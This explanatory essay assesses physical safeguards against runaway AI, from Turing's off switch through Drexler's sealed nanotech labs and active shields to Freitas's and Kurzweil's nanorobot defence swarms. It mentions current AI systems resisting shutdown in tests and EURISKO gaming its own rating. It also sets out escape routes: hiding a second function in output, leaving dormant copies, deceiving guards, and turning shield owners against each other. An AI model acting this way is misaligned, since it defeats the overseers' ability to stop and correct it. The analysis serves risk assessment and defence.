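# Nanotechnology and other physical checks on runaway AI, and why they are weak safeguards

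## What a physical check on AI is

A physical check on artificial intelligence (AI) is a physical means of stopping or limiting an AI system, such as a sealed room, a circuit inside a chip, a severed power line or, in the most ambitious proposals, swarms of microscopic machines. Engineers and futurists have proposed such checks since the 1980s as possible ways to stop an AI that nobody could trust. The idea is appealing because computers need electricity and buildings, and people control both.

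### Runaway AI, superintelligence and alignment

These proposals address runaway AI, meaning an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes and that they can no longer correct or stop. It is roughly like a car with a stuck accelerator, except that the AI can also act to prevent its operators from stopping it.

Policy documents usually call this "loss of control", and the wording of the definitions matters for physical checks. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. In the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the risk is that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An earlier wording from the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition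 has a looser condition, that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases an emergency framework on the distinction between these two cases. Only work done beforehand is useful if recovery is impossible. If it is extremely costly, governments need a plan for the sacrifices involved, and most of those that Gruetzemacher considers are physical, such as shutting down networks or power.

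A runaway AI need not be hostile, or even especially clever. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers cases in which people passively cede control as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Gruetzemacher's example is a society that has relied on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to manage without it, or cannot agree to turn it off. A working off switch is little help there because nobody will use it.

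Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it supports continued monitoring of the abilities that could combine to produce one. The Singapore Consensus cites evidence that current systems already use limited forms of these abilities in certain scenarios. These findings are compatible, because an AI that resists shutdown in a test has shown one of the abilities a runaway AI would need but may still be far from able to cause a catastrophe.

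The hardest case for any physical check is superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People trying to contain one would be like a casual chess player facing a strong chess program, who can predict that the program will win but not what its next move will be. A physical check that stops a clumsy program may not stop a superintelligence, so it matters which of the two the designer had in mind.

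Alignment is the effort to make an AI pursue what its designers or users intend. This is hard because developers train AI models towards mathematical objectives, which, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, often capture only part of what the developers want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word in a text when the real goal is accurate and helpful information. According to the report, researchers cannot yet reliably train AI systems to behave as intended, or give firm numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

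### Limiting what an AI can do

Physical containment limits what an AI can do through walls, isolation, hardware or destruction, without changing what the AI wants. Alignment tries to shape what the AI wants, much as an owner might train a dog instead of fencing it in. Some limits on AI are not physical. Researchers in AI control, for instance, try to keep unaligned systems in check within their digital environment, largely by using software to monitor other software.

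A physical check is useful because its builders do not have to understand the AI. If the check works, it works whether the AI's aims are good or terrible, and nobody has to find out which. But it also leaves those aims unchanged. An AI that wants to get out will still want to, and a superintelligence could be better at defeating the check than its builders were at designing it.

Few people now propose relying on a physical check alone. No combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable, so organisations that manage AI risk often layer several, an approach the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "defence-in-depth". A physical check may therefore be worth having as one layer even if it would fail on its own.

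### Molecular nanotechnology, assemblers and gray goo

Some of the boldest proposals depend on molecular nanotechnology, which nobody has built. Also called atomically precise manufacturing, it is the proposed ability to build machines and products with each atom placed by design. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Molecular nanotechnology would hold each molecule and guide it to a chosen place to bond, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules in a liquid or gas collide at random and some of them react.

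An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that builds other structures by positioning reactive molecules. The ribosome, a similar machine found in every living cell, follows genetic instructions to join small molecules in the right order to make a protein. Ribosomes can make only proteins, whereas the assemblers proposed in the 1980s would have made many kinds of things.

A replicator is a machine that can make copies of itself, as yeast does in bread dough. Copying matters because repeated doubling can produce large numbers quickly. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that reviewed the field around 2015, says Drexler projected a production system that could double its capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, or about two hours and 47 minutes. At that pace, one unit would become roughly 400 in a day and about 160,000 in two days, if materials and energy lasted.

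Gray goo is the scenario in which uncontrolled replicators consume the biosphere. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that this could happen only by deliberate design, not by accident. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, considered such replicators possible in principle, but thought that other dangers of the technology were more likely and would come sooner. The need for deliberate design is less reassuring if the designer could be a runaway AI. A defence made of replicators would also carry some of the same risk.

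None of this has much to do with the "nanotechnology" in shops. That word covers scratch-resistant coatings, the fine particles in sunscreen and the tiny features that manufacturers etch into computer chips. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, set out a scale that makes the gap visible:

| Level | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Chemical synthesis, nanomaterials, the patterning of very small features, biotechnology |
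| 2 | Large molecules that assemble themselves precisely; mechanical manipulation with atomic precision |
| 3 | Molecular systems, modelled on biology or on machines, that make other things |
| 4 | Atomically precise manufacturing at high volume |

The coatings and chips belong to Level 1. Peterson and colleagues expect the more substantial risks only at Level 4, and a nanotechnological defence against AI would need abilities at or near that level. No general-purpose assembler exists. In one of the most advanced experiments so far, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed 18 carbon atoms on a silicon surface, two at a time, at four degrees above absolute zero (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026).

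Open Philanthropy separates small, mobile assemblers from factory-like systems that would stay in one place, and reports that Drexler considers the evidence for the factories stronger. Machines that patrol the world looking for a dangerous AI would have to be mobile. Even with a working factory, their designers would still have to make devices that can travel, find a target and act on it outside a controlled environment.

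### Where a physical check acts

The most useful way to classify physical checks is by where they act: around the machine, inside its chips, or out in the world after the AI has spread.

A check around the machine keeps the AI in one place, usually on a computer with no network connection in a room that few people may enter. This contains only that one system. Peterson and colleagues point out that even if the first human-level AI were in an impenetrable box, knowledge of how to build such systems would spread quickly, and other people would build and release their own.

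Developers train and run most large AI systems on processors called GPUs. A hardware-level control is a mechanism in or around such a chip that limits, reports or stops its use, and it stays with the chip wherever the chip goes. Gruetzemacher suggests a related measure for autonomous machines, hardware that requires cryptographic authorisation before the machine can operate, much as a car needs its key to start. Such controls can cover far more machines than a guarded room can, but only if manufacturers fit them.

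Once an AI has copied itself elsewhere, only checks in the outside world remain. These include Drexler's active shield, an automated defence that seeks out and destroys threats, and plans to cut networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure an AI would need to operate globally: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. An AI might survive locally with fewer of these, so a shutdown that stops it from operating globally may still leave it running somewhere.

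The harm caused by a physical check rises steeply the farther from the machine it acts. Unplugging one server inconveniences its owner. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale of responses, governments shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic collateral damage to prevent something worse, and the people harmed would include patients on life support. A government would therefore be slowest to use the checks with the widest reach.

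### Turing's switch

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, gave an early statement of the idea in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast by the BBC on 15 May 1951. He supposed that a machine might come to think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected humans, as a species, to feel humbled.

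Turing mentions the switch only in passing, as a concession before a point about human pride, and does not explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment. In another talk from about the same time, Turing expected the machines to take control at some stage. Still, the idea of a switch made sense at the time, because computers were few and filled rooms. Turing guessed that imitating a human brain would take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, so anyone who wanted to stop such a program would have known where to find it.

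The switch is a weaker safeguard than it used to be, for a reason that follows from the main argument of *Can Digital Computers Think?*. Turing argued that a digital computer is universal because, with the right program, it can stand in for any rival design of calculating machine. A program is therefore not tied to the machine running it. A modern AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers and the code that uses them, so anyone who copies both to another suitable computer has the same system there.

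Switching off an AI then takes several steps where Turing needed one. The operators have to know about every copy, reach all of them before any remaining copy can make more, and be sure they have succeeded before they turn the power back on. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI may have left dormant copies on scattered devices, and so treats stopping an AI and eliminating it as separate tasks. If the power returns after the AI has been stopped but before it has been eliminated, the emergency can resume. An AI is also easiest to switch off before it has spread, when its operators may see no reason to.

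But Turing attached conditions to universality, and they still hold. The second computer must have enough storage and speed. The largest AI models need many GPUs working together, so most of the world's computers could not run a full copy at a useful pace. Turing also noted that a computer will not replace a bulldozer or a steam engine. The remaining physical checks rely on an AI's need for suitable computers to run on, and for machines or people to change anything outside them.

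### Four questions for every proposal

A physical check is useful only if it is in place before the AI it is meant to stop. An isolated room needs no new invention. Manufacturers have to build a control into a chip before they sell it. A defence made of nanomachines cannot be built until nanomachines exist, and they may arrive later than the AI.

A physical check does not always have to outthink the AI. A defence that hunts a moving opponent has to anticipate it, but a wall does not. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders need not outsmart a superintelligence if they rely on physical and mathematical limits that it cannot get around. This is persuasive about the limits themselves, since even a superintelligence cannot run a processor without current, but less so about the breaker that cuts the current, because the people who design, guard and operate it can be fooled. Gruetzemacher draws on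 research at RAND, an American policy institute, that has the more modest aim of closing off the reliable routes, so that a superintelligence must fall back on methods such as human persuasion that have a real chance of failing or being detected.

Whoever controls a check that can halt AI everywhere has power over everyone who depends on AI. Peterson and colleagues accept that a full active-shield defence system would amount to a monopoly of force, and they want its design to be open and its parts to monitor one another. A controller might also hesitate to use the check. Gruetzemacher expects decision-makers to authorise a drastic shutdown more readily if society has prepared to live through it, for example by securing food and medicine supplies.

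To assess a physical check, we need to know which single failure would defeat it, because that failure may defeat other safeguards too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, a blown fuse silences every smoke alarm on its circuit. Suppose an AI faces three safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if all three depend on the same guard, and the AI can deceive that guard one time in ten, they fail together at least one time in ten. The second and third safeguards then add almost no protection.

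## Drexler's sealed laboratories and active shields

Drexler worked out the first detailed plan for checks of this kind in *Engines of Creation*, reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006). In the eleventh chapter, he warned that runaway replicators, or gray goo, could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, and that AI systems working together could out-think whole societies. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit the book with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular replicators.

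In Drexler's plan, sealed laboratories and restricted assemblers would contain the danger for a while, giving researchers time to build active shields, which he hoped would protect the world permanently. He did the engineering for replicators and then extended the plan to AI largely by analogy, but the analogy is weaker than the engineering.

### The sealed assembler laboratory

Drexler imagined a computer accessory about the size of a thumb, with a plug at the bottom. A small, powerful computer sits above the plug, and a sphere of concentric shells at the far end surrounds a tiny workspace. The user moves simulated atoms on a screen with a joystick, and the computer directs a real molecular arm inside the sphere to make the same moves.

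The outermost layer of the sphere is a skin of sensors that signals a demolition charge deeper inside if anyone tries to remove or puncture it. Under the sensors is a thick shell of diamond composite, prestressed so that its outer layers are in tension and its inner layers in compression. A layer of thermal insulation separates this shell from the charge, which is a shell the size of a peppercorn, made of microscopic blocks of metal and oxidizer laced with electrical igniters. The charge burns in a fraction of a second and produces a gas denser than water and almost as hot as the surface of the Sun, while the diamond shell holds in the pressure. A smaller composite shell separates the charge from a second set of sensors, which can also set it off. These inner sensors surround the workspace, which is no wider than a human hair.

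The outer sensors guard against a person breaking in, and the inner ones against a device breaking out. In both cases the charge heats the workspace beyond the melting point of any possible substance. (Some tamper-responsive chip enclosures work on a similar principle, erasing their secrets when someone opens them.)

Fine wires run through all the shells to carry power and signals, so information can leave, but a machine cannot travel along a solid wire. Any machine that tried to cut its own path would meet the sensors first, and Drexler estimates that the protective layers are about a million times larger than anything that fits in the workspace. *Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 sequel, compares a centimetre of wall around a micron-sized device to a wall kilometres thick around a person. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, hosts the book online. If assemblers existed,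 this would be a convincing way to confine small objects.

### An occupant whose output is the danger

Drexler thought that simple replicators would not be very hard to contain, because they have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape, but neither reason applies to an AI.

An AI could also cause harm without getting a physical object out of the lab. Suppose a user asks an AI in the workspace for a medical device, and the AI returns a design with a hidden second function. The design leaves through the wires, as the lab's makers intended, without puncturing a sensor and setting off the charge. Firing the charge then would destroy the workspace but not the copy of the design on the user's computer. The AI could also send out an argument for its own release, or a program that runs on the computer connected to the lab.

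The lab's workspace is also too small to hold a device with the structure of a human brain. Drexler estimated that such a device, built by assemblers, would fit in less than a cubic centimetre, but a cubic centimetre is still about two million times the volume of the workspace, which is a sphere as wide as a hair.

A larger sphere with the same million-to-one ratio of protection to contents would need about a cubic metre of shells for a one-centimetre workspace. Cooling it would be a harder problem. Drexler's example of a fast AI is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug that draws fifteen megawatts and needs a water pipe as wide as itself, so any shells around it would need a hole that wide. In the thumb-sized version, the computer sits in the base, so an AI running on it would already be outside the shells.

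People can carry dangerous information out too. *Unbounding the Future* describes a researcher in Texas running experiments in a laboratory in Maine that has the secrecy of a Swiss bank. The researcher could design a lethal replicator there, confirm that it works and keep the blueprint without anyone else seeing it. Cutting the lab's wires would make it safe but useless. Operators could restrict what comes out, but safety would then depend on their judgement of the output rather than on the lab's diamond barrier.

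### Limited assemblers

Drexler paired the sealed labs with limited assemblers, because a blueprint is harmless until someone can build from it. These assemblers would make only the products their designers programmed into them, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Nobody could reprogram one without special assembler-built tools. Drexler also suggested replicators that need synthetic "vitamins" found only in a laboratory, and replicators that compare several copies of their instructions to correct mutations.

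These limits would be of some use against a runaway AI, because an AI that had sent out the design for a weapon would still need an unrestricted assembler, or a helper willing to develop one. But Drexler did not expect the restrictions to last. Modern biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, with no natural stopping point, and other groups would eventually develop it. He considered theft a harder problem than accidents because it is "a game played against intelligent opponents".

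Commercial pressure could also erode the limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, suggested in a 2001 mailing-list post that early nanotechnology would have all the recommended safety features, because a large technical advance lets engineers afford them. He suggested that the features would disappear later, when small differences in cost decided which competitors won.

### Active shields

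Drexler concluded that the world would eventually have to live with untrustworthy replicators. Walls can stop small ones, but he conceded that no fixed wall would withstand large-scale, organised malice. A lasting defence would have to respond to what attackers did.

Drexler's active shield would work somewhat like the immune system. Nanomachines would patrol for dangerous replicators, recognise them and destroy them before they multiplied. Later writers developed this idea into more detailed schemes for nanorobot immune systems. To develop the shield, Drexler wanted engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems to test defences against threats inside sealed labs and keep the defences that reliably won.

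Drexler could not describe the threats or the shields in detail, so he argued from precedent that defence was possible. Cells use molecular machines to fight viruses, and bodies use cells to fight bacteria. After a billion years of this arms race, defence still often succeeds. Defenders also fight on home ground, with prepared positions, local knowledge, stockpiles and allies, just as an immune system that recognises a germ can draw on the whole body.

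Immune systems are a weaker precedent for a planetary shield than they seem. They often fail, as Drexler acknowledged, and a species survives because some of its members do. A planetary shield would protect the only Earth there is, so there would be no others left if it failed.

Drexler called whichever organisation develops assemblers first the "leading force". He expected it to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage, which it could use to stop rivals from catching up. The shield would then have to defend only against what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory, much as police deal with criminals rather than armies.

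The leading force could also use its head start to design the shield. If automated engineering systems worked a million times faster than people, they would do a million years of engineering in one year. Drexler's coffee-mug machine is faster still, doing a human engineer's year of work every ten seconds, or about three million engineer-years in a calendar year. This is not equivalent to three million years of progress by a civilisation, because it counts the work of only one engineer. Some experiments also take time however fast the designer thinks, although Drexler expected this to slow the work less than one might suppose.

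Drexler acknowledged that dangerous replicators would be "far simpler to design than systems that can thwart them", as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The shield would also need assembler-built parts, which nobody could make until dangerous replicators were already possible. Even vigorous preparation seemed to him inadequate to prevent a time of danger. *Unbounding the Future* calls protective systems "by far the greatest challenge" it discusses, and treats regulation mainly as a way to gain time to develop them.

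An essay in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called active shields "seemingly suicidal", though its author at first had no viable alternative and found this troubling. Drexler had also pointed out that nobody had suggested a plausible alternative. The lack of alternatives is a good reason to study shields, but it does not make them more likely to work.

### From nanomachines to AI systems

Drexler argued that nanomachines can check other nanomachines, and added that AI systems can control other AI systems. His evidence was that ideas can check other ideas, as the scientific method checks nonsense, and that institutions can check other institutions, as courts do.

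In most of these examples the two sides are roughly matched. Judges and the officials they restrain are all human, and evolution shaped both the virus and the cell. A superintelligence and weaker guards would not be matched in this way. White blood cells also share the body's genes and depend on its survival, so evolution has largely shaped them to protect it. No comparable process makes an AI guard loyal, so its builders would have to solve the alignment problem for the guard too.

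Detection is also harder. In chapter 12, Drexler illustrates active shields with a space-based defence that would protect both sides without threatening either, because it fires only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them. A thousand missiles are easy to recognise, but an AI planning to escape may look like any other program. Drexler argued that a worldwide ban on AI would be almost impossible to verify because AI software is intangible. A shield against AI would face the same difficulty.

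The Foresight Institute's later work on shields, *Defend Against Physical Threats*, is more cautious. It proposes sensors and robotic enforcement against dangerous uses of robots, biotechnology and nanotechnology, which all leave something physical to observe. It contrasts these threats with AI and computer attacks, which it leaves to a separate chapter.

Drexler's model for the shield's designer was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed to discover useful rules of thumb and improve on them. Lenat and EURISKO designed fleets for a naval war game and won the national championship in 1981 and 1982. Lenat credited himself with about 60 percent of the result. But EURISKO also produced what Drexler calls parasites, such as a rule that reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as a co-discoverer of every valuable new conjecture. Lenat had to give the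 program more rules to remove them.

A parasite in a shield's design process could be disastrous because the system might produce defences that score well in laboratory battles but fail outside. A hostile system might do this on purpose. Human reviewers could not keep up, since the coffee-mug machine would complete 2,880 engineer-years of design in an eight-hour working day. If the leading force cannot trust that machine, the machine has the million-year head start instead.

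Drexler saw the problem, and although he expected little trouble in making reliable hardware for AI, he asked how the software could be made reliable. He proposed building AI systems from many parts that check one another, including parts that reject actions on ethical grounds, as a conscience does. He also pointed out that an AI system for engineering need not resemble a person. It could be a marketplace of simple programs, some suggesting design changes and others analysing them, with no single mind in charge.

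The marketplace is Drexler's best answer, because a collection of narrow tools may have no aims of its own. But someone still has to decide which designs are good, and EURISKO's parasitic heuristic shows how a process can exploit that decision. Drexler also offers the reassurance that fast AI systems would have more time for second thoughts, but this helps only if their aims are already good.

So the shield depends on trustworthy AI engineering and cannot replace it. It could still be worth building, because it might protect a group that had solved alignment for its own systems against systems built by others.

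### The bridge and its cables

Drexler argued that redundancy makes systems reliable, using the example of a suspension bridge that needs five cables to stand. Each cable breaks at random about once a year, and a crew takes a day to replace it. With exactly five cables, the bridge would fall about every 73 days. With six, Drexler wrote, it would last about ten years, and with more it would outlast the Earth. A web edition of the book flags an error in the example, but the 2006 edition leaves the figures unchanged, so they are worth recomputing.

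The six-cable bridge falls if two cables break on the same day. There are 15 possible pairs, and each cable has a one-in-365 chance of breaking on any given day. The daily chance of collapse is therefore about 15 × (1/365)², or one in 8,900, which gives an average life of about 24 years.

But a cable that snaps at 11 p.m. is still broken when another snaps at 1 a.m. If "same day" means within 24 hours of the first break, the daily chance is about 6/365 × 5/365, or one in 4,400. The average life falls to about 12 years, which is closer to Drexler's figure.

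A common cause, such as an earthquake, could break every cable at once. If the chance of such an event is one in 10,000 each day, the average wait for it is 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and adding cables does not lengthen it. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for breaks within 24 hours and the second is for breaks on the same date.

| Cables (five needed) | Drexler's figure | Recomputed, independent breaks only | With the common cause added |
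| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | About 10 years | 12 or 24 years | 8 or 13 years |
| 10 | Over 10 million years | 5 or 31 billion years | 27 years |
| 15 | Over 10,000 times the Earth's age | Over 600 billion times the Earth's age | 27 years |

On his own assumptions, Drexler's larger figures are, if anything, far too low. The key assumption is that the cables fail independently. Going from ten cables to fifteen multiplies the bridge's calculated life by hundreds of billions, but a rare event that breaks the cables together cancels the whole gain. For the bridge to last a thousand years on average, its owners would have to keep the daily chance of such an event below about one in 365,000.

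Drexler knew that redundancy works best when the parts are independent, and that a dozen spare parts are useless if they share a fatal design error. For reliable transport between two islands, he recommended two well-separated bridges of different designs, plus a tunnel, a ferry and a pair of airports. For software, he cited researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who had several programmers solve the same problem separately and let their programs vote on the answer. Voting helps against mistakes that only one programmer makes, but less so if they all misread the same instructions.

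### Why an adversary looks for common causes

The odds of random failure are a poor guide to how long the bridge will stand against a saboteur. Rust weakens cables at random, but a saboteur who has studied the bridge will attack the anchorage that holds all fifteen, or bribe the repair crew.

A runaway AI trying to get past a shield would have similar targets, and adding more defensive machines of the same design would not remove them. If one engineering system designed all the machines, a single flaw in its work could disable them all. If all the machines accepted commands from one authority, the AI would only need to deceive that authority or steal its credentials.

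The Foresight Institute's answer is a "multipolar" shield, whose parts belong to different powers and monitor one another. If one part turns rogue, the others combine to stop it. This "mutually suspicious" system, as the institute calls it, improves on a shield with one owner because it deals well with a single corrupt part. The institute also wants all parties to deploy an openly published system at the same time, under agreed rules. Open publication lets more people find flaws before deployment, but any flaw they miss would be present everywhere at once.

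Deploying such a shield is also dangerous. A country that expects a rival to deploy one first has a reason to attack before the rival can, and the institute says it has "no simple answer" to this. A runaway AI might not have to defeat the shield's machines if it could persuade one of the owners that another was about to seize control.

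## Nanorobot defence swarms and Kurzweil's exception for AI

In the 2000s, writers on nanotechnology began to describe Drexler's active shield as an immune system for the planet, and to calculate what it would have to do. Its best-known advocate was Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who thought defenders could match any level of hostile nanotechnology. But he expected no technical measure to work against an AI more intelligent than the people who built the defence.

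### How fast gray goo could spread

The debate began with Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who dated his anxiety about new technology to the day he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) described Drexler's shield as a form of immune system for the biosphere and rejected it as too dangerous. Nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas then tried to quantify the threat in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000). He estimated that a replicator able to digest every kind of living matter would need at least 70 million atoms and about 100 seconds to copy itself, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

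In *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses*, Kurzweil (2006) used the 100-second figure to calculate how long gray goo would need to consume all living matter. He divided the number of carbon atoms in the biosphere by the number in one nanorobot to get the number of copies, then counted the doublings needed to reach that number from a single machine. His printed figures are inconsistent, because 10⁴⁵ carbon atoms and a million atoms per nanorobot would mean 10³⁹ copies, but he prints 10³⁴.

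| Version | Carbon atoms in living things | Atoms per nanorobot | Copies | Doublings | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil's starting figures, worked forwards | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁶ | 10³⁹ | 130 | 3.6 hours |
| Kurzweil's printed result, worked backwards | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁶ | 10³⁴ | 113 | 3.1 hours |
| Freitas's figures | 5 × 10⁴⁰ | 7 × 10⁷ | 7 × 10³² | 109 | 3.0 hours |

The error is probably in the 10⁴⁵ figure, because Freitas's estimate of the carbon in living things is about 5 × 10⁴⁰ atoms. This makes little difference to the answer, since being wrong by a factor of 100,000 adds only 17 doublings, or 28 minutes.

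Both men thought travel would slow a real outbreak. Freitas assumed that drifting nanorobots could move at about ten metres per second, the average wind speed, so an outbreak that began in one place would take about a month to cover the world. Kurzweil therefore worried more about an attack in two stages. In the first, the machines spread for several weeks while using only one in every thousand trillion carbon atoms. In the second, they all start to multiply where they are at a set moment. Kurzweil estimated that the fifty doublings needed to finish would take about 90 minutes. By Freitas's inventory, the machines hidden during the first stage would contain roughly one kilogram of carbon in total, scattered over the planet.

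The 90-minute estimate doesn't account for heat. Freitas estimated that building a kilogram of nanomachines by any foreseeable method would give off about 100 megajoules, and the machines would convert half the biosphere in the last doubling. If that doubling took 100 seconds, the Earth's surface would reach more than 2,000°C and burn up the living matter the machines were feeding on. To keep the surface below the boiling point of water, the last doubling would have to take about 12 days, and the whole heat-limited stage about twice that. An attacker who wanted to warm the planet by no more than about 4°C, which Freitas considered close to the limit for immediate detection, would need about 20 months.

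But an attacker who only wants to kill does not have to convert everything. In Freitas's version of the two-stage attack, the machines stop copying themselves in the second stage and only destroy. He calculated that five trillion of them inside a human body, weighing about 40 grams, could kill the person in one second. If the body's own monitors caught the infestation at one milligram, the machines would need about 60 years to kill the person.

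### Defenders that do not replicate

Freitas concluded that the defence had to be in place before the attack. While the intruders are still multiplying, equally advanced defenders have several advantages. Their owners can manufacture them in advance and station them everywhere. The defenders can concentrate on fighting, whereas the intruders must also copy themselves and stay hidden. It also takes less effort to break a complicated machine than to build one. Once the intruders stop multiplying and start destroying, only the advantage of advance preparation remains in full.

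He gave a simple condition for holding an outbreak steady:

mass of defenders ≥ mass of intruders × (time to find and disable one intruder ÷ time an intruder takes to copy itself)

Suppose the intruders copy themselves every 100 seconds. If a defender needs ten seconds to find and disable one, a defending force with a tenth of the intruders' mass can contain them. If the intruders are so well disguised that each search takes 1,000 seconds, the defenders need ten times the intruders' mass.

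Freitas's figures for the search are surprisingly modest. Inspecting every non-bacterial cell in the living world once a year would take about 10²¹ microscopic monitors. Packed together, they would fill a cube ten metres on a side, and they would use about ten gigawatts, or roughly 0.1 percent of the power people generated at the time.

Freitas also designed a defence against "gray dust", airborne replicators that live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and could darken the sky. Crews at a million sites, about one per town, would each launch 88 kilograms of nanorobots carrying pieces of a fine net. Together the pieces would cover the Earth and sift the whole atmosphere in about a day. This would be too slow to keep the sky clear, because within three and a half hours of instruments first detecting it, the dust could go from blocking one percent of sunlight to blocking nearly all of it. But the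 dust would then lack the light to keep growing exponentially, so the nets could catch up.

While writing his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil debated with Freitas whether defensive nanorobots would need to copy themselves. In Freitas's scheme, as Kurzweil (2006) described it in a talk, a surveillance network detects the intruders, designers quickly work out an antidote, and factories mass-produce it, so the defenders don't need to self-replicate. Kurzweil agreed that this would work in the early stages, but he expected that once the hostile machines had become intelligent and varied, defenders would have to multiply on the spot, as immune cells do. The Foresight Institute had asked nanotechnologists not to develop machines that can replicate in nature, and Kurzweil wanted an exemption for this nanorobot immune system.

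Kurzweil was just as doubtful about safeguards built into the replicators. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had proposed a "broadcast architecture", in which a replicator cannot copy itself without instructions from a secure server. Kurzweil pointed out that an attacker could alter the design so that each machine kept its instructions and passed them on. Engineers could give the machines too little memory to hold the full instructions, but the attacker could add more. Encryption might help for a while, but he noted how easily people had broken the copy protection on music files. In his view, each layer of protection works only up to a certain level of sophistication.

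### Joy's autoimmunity objection

Joy argued that nothing could stop the shield from "developing autoimmune problems" and attacking the biosphere it was meant to protect. He expected the same difficulty with shields against robots and genetically engineered organisms, and thought the shields' side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He proposed relinquishment instead, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies, and was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons. Freitas's paper did not change his mind. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Joy responded in late 2000 that a shield against replicators was "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it.

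Kurzweil replied that people get autoimmune diseases too, yet nobody would choose to live without an immune system, since most of us would die within weeks. He also thought the shield would develop whether or not anyone decided to build it, just as antivirus software had developed through many small responses to new attacks.

The reply shows that a risky defence can be worth having, but it doesn't establish that a nanorobot shield is worth its risks. A body needs its immune system because germs are already everywhere. Hostile replicators don't exist yet, so the case for a shield depends on whether an attack is more likely than a malfunction, and nobody has good estimates of either probability.

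Joy's objection also applies much more strongly to Kurzweil's shield than to Freitas's, because Kurzweil's defenders would keep multiplying if they malfunctioned. The number of Freitas's defenders would stay fixed, and people could stop making more. Kurzweil admitted that self-replicating defenders spreading quietly through the biosphere look exactly like the first stage of the stealth attack. "But how can you tell?" he asked. If a runaway AI could take control of that swarm, it would not need to build its own.

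But relinquishment also has a serious weakness. Freitas and Merkle argued that a ban would fail and would hold back the groups most likely to develop defences while others kept developing the technology. By 2003 Joy had moved closer to their view, saying that the good guys needed a head start.

### Kurzweil's ladder

In the same talk, Kurzweil (2006) said that a defence has to be more intelligent than the threat it counters. Nanorobots could protect people from engineered viruses, and intelligent technology could protect them from hostile nanorobots. Strong AI, meaning AI at or above the human level, is the exception because there is nothing more intelligent to guard against it. He said there is not much you can do if a system is more intelligent than you and wants to destroy you.

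In his essay, after several pages of practical advice on nanotechnology and disease, Kurzweil wrote that "no purely technical strategy" would work against hostile AI, since the more intelligent side will "always" get round the defences of the less intelligent one. As a social remedy, he proposed that people practise liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity, so that the AI that grows out of their society will share those values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he added, and he did not claim that it was foolproof.

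Kurzweil was hopeful because he expected AI to run inside people's bodies and brains until humans and machines formed one civilisation, rather than arrive like an alien invasion. Even if that happened, it would not determine which values the AI picked up. Kurzweil conceded that society's values are inconsistent and conflicted, and even a good society can train an AI badly. His remedy is the hope that AI will become aligned through its upbringing, and it includes no physical safeguard.

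James Hughes thought technical defences could extend to AI. In a 2007 talk published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he proposed expanding the international networks that respond to computer viruses so that they could also detect and counter dangerous machine minds. Kurzweil also took some comfort from these networks, which had kept viruses to a nuisance. But people wrote both the viruses and the antivirus programs, so this precedent, like Drexler's, is a contest between roughly equal sides.

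### Does the greater intelligence always win?

Kurzweil's conclusion depends on the word "always", which the evidence in his talk does not support. He said that the civilisation with the more sophisticated technology has "generally" prevailed. The winners were also no cleverer as a species than the losers, but had better weapons or more of them.

The first of three good reasons to doubt the rule is the physical limits that Gruetzemacher would have defenders rely on. No attacker can convert the biosphere without giving off heat, which limits how fast it can work. But intelligence can move some of these limits. Freitas got 12 days by assuming 100 megajoules of waste heat per kilogram, because he knew of no design that would do much better. Drexler had suggested that nearly reversible chemistry might cut this to 0.1 megajoules, in which case the last doubling could take as little as 1,000 seconds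 without boiling the oceans. So a superintelligence could not remove the limit, but it might reduce weeks to minutes.

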